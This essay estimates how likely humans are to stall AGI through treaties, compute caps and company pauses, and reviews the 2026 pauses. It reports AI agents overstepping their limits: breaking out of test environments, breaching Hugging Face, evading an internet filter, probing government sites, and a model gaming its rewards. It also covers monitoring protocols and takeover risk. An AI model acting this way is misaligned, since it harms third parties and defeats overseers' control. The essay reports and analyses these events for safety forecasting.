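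Progress might also slow under the cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations that help more in larger training runs could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho reports that it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A ban on larger runs would stop developers from making such gains. In an extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capabilities eventually stop improving if computation stops growing. But the transformer experiments used at most a millionth of the computation that the treaty would allow, so it is risky to extrapolate from them.

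Evidence suggests that research would continue under a cap on computation. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two large language models. He found that researchers could still have developed half of them if limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight H100 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that came close to the best despite restrictions on its developer's hardware. Ho notes that AI improved in the year before his article even though training runs grew little.

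The ban on research therefore matters at least as much as the cap. If it reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a 100-fold margin would last about 11 years instead of four. But the research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

More efficient algorithms also make cheating easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if efficiency triples each year, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s will need only about 1,000 two years later and little more than 100 after four years. The MIRI team estimates that a dangerous training run could go from fairly easy to find to difficult to find in about four years. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, which makes a hidden project cheaper still.

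### Who could carry on

A company that stops alone can't delay AGI for long. Bostrom put the leader's advantage at only a few months. The MIRI team estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The last column of the table uses the earlier illustrative spread of arrival dates, in which transformative AGI would arrive before 2043 without a halt, most often in the five years before that date.

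| Who stops | Who could continue | Possible delay | Chance that the delay pushes transformative AGI past 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Its competitors | 3 months | 3% |
| The United States | Chinese companies | 6 months | 6% |
| The United States and China | Developers in other countries | 2 years | 24% |
| Every country | Secret projects | 5 to 10 years, if the halt lasts | 60% to 80% |

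The estimates for the United States and for the two countries together measure how long others would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped. AGI might be delayed for longer, because the others would then have no leader to copy. Suppose American companies are four years from AGI, while Chinese companies are six months behind and would progress at 70% of the American speed after catching up. If the Americans stop, AGI arrives in about 6.2 years instead of four, a delay of more than two years. If the Chinese companies could match the American speed, the delay would be six months.

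There is some evidence that Chinese companies would be slower. In October 2026 Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho reported that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do (summarised on Epoch AI's *Anson Ho* page). They therefore have less AI income to spend on chips, although some can also use income from advertising or cloud computing.

Efficiency gains help followers catch up. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computation can match the leader's present model in about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, one year if it improves tenfold and nine months if it improves 20-fold. The newest estimates of efficiency gains therefore suggest that even a large advantage in chips gives a lead of only about a year.

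The same arithmetic applies to developers of open-weight models, who can be in any country. A halt would not take away the models they already have. In 2026 the best open-weight models took up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer outside the treaty could start from one of them instead of training a new model from scratch.

### Secret projects and broken promises

People who pretend to take part in a worldwide halt are the most likely to defeat it. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments might stockpile chips before a ban or keep inspectors out of military data centres. The MIRI team thinks smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Just 1,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is 30 times the treaty's limit for a training run.

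The proponents reply that very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them, and two or three companies make most of the memory. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and the power lines that supply it are visible in satellite images.

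These are good reasons to think that governments could find a very large secret project, but much weaker reasons to think they could find 1,000 chips that somebody bought or smuggled before the treaty began. China is also developing its own supply chain, and companies and smaller groups continue to publish methods for training a model across many separate sites.

The draft treaty allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own suspicious site. The other country would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. A refusal would look suspicious, but suspicion might not be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier example of a race, a country had to expect at least a 72% chance of getting caught in time to be deterred.

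Enforcement is harder still against a powerful country. The treaty's commentary cites American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither country had nuclear weapons. If the United States bombed Chinese data centres, or China bombed American ones, it would probably risk a nuclear war. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

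Barnett replies that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI programmes would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. The same fear could persuade them to accept inspections they would refuse today. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet they agreed to intrusive inspections in the START I treaty of 1991. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years after it took effect in 1994. This is a fair argument about how a halt might begin, but it is less convincing about the tenth year, because a successful halt prevents the events that would keep people afraid.

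Barnett also expects political support for a halt to become harder to secure as people come to depend on AI at work and at home. Companies will lobby against restrictions, and investors have already put large sums into data centres, expecting AI to keep improving. Allowing people to use existing models would make a halt less unpopular, but it would not satisfy investors who had paid for future ones.

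### What an attempt needs most

Agreement between the United States and China would make the largest difference. If only one of them halts, the halt gains only the time the other needs to overtake it, unless the other is much slower. If both agreed, they could probably get most other countries to join, since their allies supply most of the equipment for making advanced chips.

After that, the most important condition is probably an early start. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If a developer has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to look for small groups of chips that might be running a copy, and no known method can prove that every copy is gone. A model that can do AI research is a particular problem because it could keep improving algorithms after governments stopped human researchers. In August 2025 the MIRI team thought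 existing models were not obviously good enough to do this. A year later, Barnett described AI companies as racing to automate AI research.

The longer a halt has to last, the more likely it is to collapse politically. If a treaty has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. Halving the yearly risk raises these chances to 77% and 60%. But if algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, a compute cap set 100 times below what AGI would need today fails after about four years, even if every government complies. Governments would then have to lower the cap repeatedly and search for ever smaller clusters, so a halt of ten years or more probably needs an effective ban on research as well as lasting political support.

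## What do the pauses and political decisions of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic then stopped some of their own training, and by the end of November Anthropic had also postponed training its next model. These pauses are the best evidence so far of how leading developers respond to alarming behavior by their own systems. People ordered each pause, so the pauses bear on how likely humans are to stall AGI development.

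### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On July 16 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

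The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents then gained wider access and moved through the company's internal network, taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit security flaws, but the test did not include attacking Hugging Face.

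OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. The company later acknowledged that it had failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The developers reacted strongly even though nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Governments similarly restricted human cloning before anybody had cloned a person.

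### OpenAI's first pause

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

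On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in another model, Astra, which it was preparing for release. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

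No government ordered the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold until August 28, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead. On September 1, less than four weeks after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. It judged the safeguards good enough for release, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

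OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of this burden will continue, because the new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computation as the model use it checks. But this extra computation slows research much less than a ban on large training runs would.

OpenAI said it was confident in Astra partly because of a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI could therefore point to a measurable improvement to justify resuming work, but the test covered only the conditions OpenAI had thought to include.

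### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment, which left the models connected to the internet even though their instructions said they had no access. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

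According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused, for several weeks, RL on unreleased models in the training environments it considered riskier. By August 31, both sets of tests and most of the RL had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring software.

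Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a temporary pause in advanced training. Anthropic had already interrupted its work twice that year. In February it undid three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month. New environments had been arriving faster than staff could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which might teach them to hide that reasoning. During the freeze Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

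The April freeze began three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so a company may pause its work without a public scandal. Outsiders therefore can't estimate from news reports alone how often companies pause.

Anthropic also tested whether flawed training could cause the kind of behaviour seen in the summer's incidents. It trained a model in 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

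If flawed training environments are a large part of the problem, a company can repair them in weeks or months and then continue. But Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause, and it later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. A developer that cannot reliably detect the problem may resume too early and have to stop again.

In February, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Six months later it paused some training anyway. That pause was too small to threaten its competitive position, so the new policy may still be a good guide to whether Anthropic would accept a long halt alone.

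### OpenAI stops again

OpenAI's improvements did not prevent another incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a much broader pause covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the broader pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

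Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra as more reliable in this respect than GPT-5.6 Sol. A good result for one model evidently does not guarantee the same for the next, so developers may repeatedly have to decide whether to shelve a model.

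### The campaign to slow down

People inside the companies were also asking for a slower pace. By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for greater coordination. Anthropic said it could pace its own development alone, but that pacing the whole industry needs agreement between companies and governments. It said the world would benefit from having a lawful and verifiable way to pace the industry as soon as possible.

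Two researchers left Anthropic around this time and publicly criticised the industry (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Jacob Coxon warned that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and Joe Benton said they were investing too little in safety.

Anthropic's chief executive made a similar argument on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. One of his two main reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

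Amodei was not asking for a halt. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
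3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) fairly objects that evaluators let outsiders check what Anthropic does but don't slow the company down. The steps that would slow the industry depend on others. For instance, American competition law may prevent rival companies from agreeing on a pace, so Amodei wanted the government to exempt them.

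He also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*. The list includes bans on clearly dangerous uses, joint testing before release, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He ranked a broad slowdown or temporary halt as the hardest, and thought it unlikely in the near future because countries might cheat and compliance would be hard to verify.

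Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops advanced models, wrote "Dario is right". But he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

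If Musk is right, companies could get steadily closer to AGI in private. Transformative AGI would still be late if they withheld it for long enough, because the 2023 definition requires systems that work at scale. Withholding it would matter much less to a forecast of when a laboratory first builds AGI.

Even if Amodei's plan succeeded completely, the result might not count as a stall, because a two-year delay pushes transformative AGI past 2043 in only 24% of cases under the illustrative spread of arrival dates given earlier.

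### How governments responded

President Trump rejected the slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes an accusation in China's *Global Times* that the proposal was an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. Both reactions are close to what the prisoner's dilemma predicts, since each side treats restraint as helping its rival.

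On September 29 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. That day, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The accord may make dangerous behaviour easier to notice, but it does not require anyone to stop training.

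The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. These steps are modest compared with the inspections a worldwide halt would need. They could matter more after a serious accident, because a government that hears about it quickly from its rival may be less likely to assume an attack and more willing to discuss a joint response.

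Some members of Congress wanted stronger measures. Rep. Lieu's office published a page on one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. A proposal is weak evidence of a coming stall, though, since many bills never become law.

So far, the government's response fits the view that officials want AI's benefits and fear losing a race for them. But Trump's refusal is much weaker evidence about what his successors will do.

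### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. It had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if its security and safety work is not good enough by then. The company had also delayed the full internal use of an advanced model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

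Unlike the summer's pauses, the pretraining delay was not a response to an incident. It also came at a difficult time commercially. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its value had fallen from a peak of $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the delays as costly. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors did not obviously punish the company for waiting.

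Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was reassigning more than 100 people, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

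Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of AI research 12% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out 50% to 75% of the time. Older models could still help during the wait, so research would slow by less than these percentages. The slowdown could still be important, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

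Despite this, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can make AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If fear of China is the only obstacle to a pause, good inspections could remove it, but they would not change Amodei's mind if he would reject a pause even with China's full participation.

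The laws Amodei proposed could nevertheless make a stall easier. Mathur reports that they would let regulators block a model's training and its use inside a company, as well as its release. Amodei wants regulators to use this power against unacceptable risks, but a later government with a lower tolerance for risk could use it to stop development for years.

### How much time the pauses cost

The table compares the main interruptions of 2026. The February rollback is not in it because it undid only three days of training.

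| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its main RL environments | Testing and repair of those environments | Flawed environments and accidental training on models' reasoning | About a month |
| OpenAI, July–August | RL on the latest models intended for release, and risky uses of tools | Work that met the new controls, as OpenAI restored it | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for most of this RL, longer for the largest run |
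| OpenAI, August | Work on Astra that missed new security requirements | Work on Astra that met them | Possible Critical cybersecurity capability | Weeks, with some smaller runs still on hold on September 1 |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL | Other RL | Unauthorised access by Claude models | Several weeks for most of the RL |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | Work on less capable models | An agent's escape from internet controls, or earlier probes of government sites | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
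| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model and general release of new ones | Safety and security work | No incident | At least six weeks for pretraining |

None of the completed pauses came close to stalling transformative AGI. Based on the spread of arrival dates given earlier, a six-week delay would have only a 1.4% chance of pushing it past 2043, and a two-week delay about a 0.5% chance. These figures assume that each pause delayed AGI by its full length. The actual effect is probably smaller, because other research continued and competitors could keep working.

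But repeated pauses could add up. If every leading developer lost six weeks of progress each year from the start of 2027 to the start of 2043, the total delay would be about 1.8 years, enough to push transformative AGI past the deadline in about 22% of cases on the same spread. A stall could therefore happen without a treaty or a single long halt, but only if all the leaders kept pausing, and the companies did not coordinate their pauses in 2026.

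The pauses are good evidence that developers will accept some delay and expense for safety, even without a legal order. OpenAI interrupted its most important work at least twice in three months, and Anthropic held back a model just after going public. Both companies acted after little visible damage, so a serious accident might lead them to stop for much longer.

But the companies kept control over when to resume, and most of their stops covered only part of their work. A company can pause for a few weeks without falling behind when it is months ahead, or when its main rival has stopped too. Its willingness to do this is weak evidence about whether it would give up its lead. For a long stall, the American government's refusal to require a slowdown seems more important than the companies' willingness to pause.

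### How much a forecast should change

Bayes' rule gives a way to update a forecast after a new event. It compares how likely the event was if a stall is coming with how likely it was if no stall is coming. Start with the 30% chance of a human stall from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Suppose a short pause was 80% likely if a stall is coming and 50% likely otherwise. The new estimate is:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 41%

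These inputs are all illustrative, and the result depends on the difference between the 80% and the 50%. If a pause was equally likely either way, the estimate stays at 30%, however dramatic it was.

| Chance of a short pause if a stall is coming | Chance of a short pause if no stall is coming | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 80% | 21% |

The last row describes a world where voluntary pauses prevent a stall. If companies fix their problems quickly and persuade governments that they can regulate themselves, officials may see less need for a law.

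The six interruptions in the table are also not independent evidence. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's investigation, and both companies were responding to similar weaknesses in their testing and training, so after the first pause the others were much less surprising. Applying the 80% and 50% to each interruption as if it were independent would count the same evidence several times and raise the estimate from 30% to 88%.

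The calculation should also include evidence against a stall. Suppose a president's public refusal to slow AI was 60% likely if a stall is coming and 90% likely otherwise. Adding that refusal to one short pause brings the estimate back down from 41% to about 31%.

The two-step method gives a similar result. Earlier, it multiplied a 50% chance of serious action by a 60% chance that the action would last long enough, which gave the same 30%. The events of 2026 might raise the chance of action to 60%, since developers and officials now take the danger more seriously. But if the shortness of the pauses lowers the chance that action would last long enough to 50%, the result is still 30%.

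A small increase in the estimated probability of a stall seems reasonable, perhaps a few percentage points. Brief pauses after security failures are likely whether or not a stall is coming, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already expected pressure on AI to grow as AGI approached. The heads of competing companies have publicly supported slowing down, which is more surprising, but they have not agreed to a halt.

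A binding law would justify a much larger change. If a law giving American regulators the power to stop training runs had a 40% chance of passing if a stall were coming and a 10% chance otherwise, its passage would raise the estimated probability of a stall from 30% to 63%.

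## What do forecasters, expert panels and markets say?

Few people besides Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have published a probability that humans will stall AGI. Most published forecasts concern smaller or different events, such as a company interrupting its training, a government requiring licences, or the United States and China agreeing to a pause. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also relevant, because some include the possibility of a stall and others don't.

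### Timelines with and without a stall

The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts, including Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 for an automated coder, assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any deliberate slowdown.

In a footnote to *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly says that his AGI forecasts assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it exists by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

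Other forecasts are about when AGI will actually arrive. To predict on a forecasting site when the first AGI system will appear, forecasters have to allow for a stall along with every other cause of delay.

A forecast of the first kind can be converted into the second:

P(AGI by the date) = P(AGI by the date if nobody stalls it) × P(no stall)

Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nothing stalls it, and a 30% chance of being stalled past that date. If the two are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by that date is 60% × 70%, or 42%.

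The chance of a halt may well depend on how soon AGI would otherwise arrive. Alexander thinks that pauses are more likely in worlds with longer timelines, which leave more time for warnings and negotiations. Suppose governments order a long halt in 20% of the worlds where AGI would otherwise arrive by the date and in 45% of the others. The overall chance of a halt is still 30%, but the chance of AGI by the date rises to 48%. Rapid progress could instead frighten governments into acting. If they order a halt in 40% of the fast worlds and 15% of the slow ones, the chance of AGI by the date falls to 36%.

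A forecast of AGI's actual arrival already includes the chance of a stall, so discounting it for a stall counts that chance twice. For example, multiplying a 42% forecast by 70% to allow for a stall gives 29%, which is too low.

The calculation also works in reverse. If forecasters gave AGI a 60% chance without a stall and a 42% chance overall, the implied chance of a stall would be 1 − 42/60, or 30%. Both numbers have to come from the same people and use the same definition of AGI. The gap between Kokotajlo's date and Alexander's isn't evidence about stalling, since they forecast different milestones and both assume no pause.

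### What Alexander expects regulation to delay

Alexander expects regulation to delay the use of AGI much more than its invention. He defines a "diffusion gap", which starts when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when it does half of knowledge work. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He attributes much of the chance of a gap longer than three years to regulation, and almost all of the chance of one longer than ten.

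Alexander doesn't expect regulation to hold AI back everywhere. Regulation has delayed Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, by only about five years. AI will be able to do some kinds of work without government approval, and he thinks success there will help it win approval elsewhere. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s.

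We can use his figures to estimate roughly how much this delay matters by 2043. We assume that the arrival date and the diffusion gap are independent, that dates are spread evenly between the ones he gives, and that gaps longer than ten years last up to 30. Under these assumptions, AGI exists by 2043 in about 70% of cases, but it does half of knowledge work by then in only about a third of cases. If every gap lasted less than three years, the latter share would rise to about two thirds.

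Most of this delay would not stall the development of AGI, because a law that bars AI lawyers from court doesn't stop anyone from building a system that could do the job. The delay could matter more for transformative AGI, which has to work at scale, though the 2023 definition does not require every profession to allow such systems.

### A pause agreed by the United States and China

Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations for an international pause would succeed if the United States decided today that it wanted one and approached China. Success means a well-designed pause that satisfies both countries and most of the AI safety community. China has some reason to agree, since it is behind and would gain time, and its leaders have said that they worry about AI. But Alexander cites China's reputation as a difficult negotiating partner and doubts that the Trump administration would handle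 the talks well.

The second is a chance of about 40% that the two countries will agree to such a pause before AI reaches the "point of no return", which he defines as the point after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The 15% applies only if the American government wants a pause, whereas the 40% also covers the possibility that no American government ever seeks one. The 40% is still higher because it covers many years, in which voters could elect a different government or an accident could change people's minds.

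The 40% is probably the closest published figure to a forecast of a human stall, but it is too high as an estimate of one because the pause could come after AGI. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that the point of no return comes within ten years of AGI and a 75% chance that it comes within 50, so there could be plenty of time for a late agreement. If half of the agreements came before AGI, the chance of a pause that delays AGI would be only 20%. The 40% also leaves out badly designed pauses and halts by one country, which could delay AGI too, and this makes the estimate too low.

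If such a pause began before AGI, it would very likely delay AGI past 2043. Alexander thinks a good pause, in which both countries agree on a slow rate of training and monitor each other's data centres, could delay it by 20 to 50 years. He is less optimistic about a complete stop because small groups outside the two countries' control could eventually get ahead.

His forecast depends a lot on whether there is what he calls a warning shot, an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as September 11 or the start of the COVID-19 pandemic did. He puts the chance of one before the point of no return at 50%. He doesn't say how much it would raise the chance of a pause, but, for example, a 60% chance with a warning shot and 20% without one would average to his 40%. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of his definition, so most of this uncertainty remains after the events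 of 2026.

### How much political will a stall needs

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several levels of political will and how much time each would give for safety work. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most cooperative plan and 75% where almost nobody makes an effort. The last column of the table treats this extra time as a delay to AGI and uses the same illustrative spread of arrival dates as before.

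| Plan | Who cooperates | Time for safety work | Chance that the delay pushes transformative AGI past 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries | 10 years | 80% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 12% to 36% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 2% to 9% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | About 0% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 0% |

A 30% chance of a human stall is hard to reach without Plan A. Plan A would need a probability of about 38% if the only alternatives were Plans D and E, or about 11% if the alternative were always a two-year delay under Plan B. Greenblatt recommends that people who want to reduce the risk work mainly on Plans C and D, which would hardly ever cause a stall.

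The figures in the last column may be too high, since companies could spend some of the extra time on safety after they had built AGI. Ten years of careful work that began once the first AGI system existed would not delay that system, although it might delay transformative AGI.

### Bets on company pauses

There are much more detailed forecasts of pauses by companies. Some come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 10 cents, the implied probability is about 10%. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus instead combines probabilities that its users submit.

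Kalshi has a contract on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind will pause AI research for safety reasons. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a pause of any length counts, whether in development or training "on any model" or in any other AI research. The version that runs to January 1, 2027 stood at 10% on June 3, 2026 (ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*) and at 13% on June 8 (Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*).

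Within about two months, OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks, which seems to fit those terms easily. Anthropic's April freeze on its training environments might have met them even before June, but Anthropic had not yet disclosed it. Employees of the four companies may not trade the contract, so those who knew about the freeze could not legally move the price by trading on that knowledge.

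A pause also has to become public before the contract can pay. The short version of the rules on Solflare lists *The New York Times* as the source for verifying the outcome. Suppose there was a 70% chance that some company would pause, a 40% chance that it would disclose the pause, and a 50% chance that the *Times* would then report it in terms that satisfied the contract. The correct price would be 14%, close to the actual price. A low price could therefore mean that traders expected no pause, or that they expected pauses that would go unreported.

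OpenAI's new procedures may make very short pauses routine. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools that alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must immediately pause the training run or test. One unexplained alert could technically satisfy Kalshi's wording while delaying AGI by only a few hours.

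The price was also unreliable because so few people traded. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading in 24 hours and about $5,000 in all. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* gives a total of $27,258, perhaps because it counts volume differently. Kalshi holds a member to account for the size of a position once it reaches $25,000, so a single rich trader could have dominated the market without reaching that threshold. By contrast, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported that traders had put $6 million into Polymarket's contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock-market listing by October 28.

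In October, Polymarket announced a much higher figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) repeated the figure on October 10 and told investors in AI infrastructure that it was far too high to ignore. The article gave neither the contract's rules nor the amount of money behind the price. Without the rules, we can't tell whether stopping one risky training run would have counted as a pause, or whether Anthropic would have had to stop all training.

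Whatever the market's rules were, the 40% can't have been a forecast of anything like a stall. Only three weeks of October were left, and if a pause had a 40% chance of starting in any three-week period, one would be almost certain within a year. Traders might reasonably have believed that about brief pauses, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both interrupted their work several times in 2026, but they could hardly have believed it about a halt lasting years.

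How a market contract resolves could depend heavily on its wording. Anthropic's postponement of its next model came too late for an October contract, but a similar contract for November would have raised a dispute about whether a company can pause training it has not started.

Pethokoukis wrote in July that prediction market prices could be a sign of an AI slowdown. Kalshi's definition, however, includes pauses that would not slow AI much, so a high price there does not necessarily mean that traders expect a substantial slowdown.

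### A stricter question, with a lower answer

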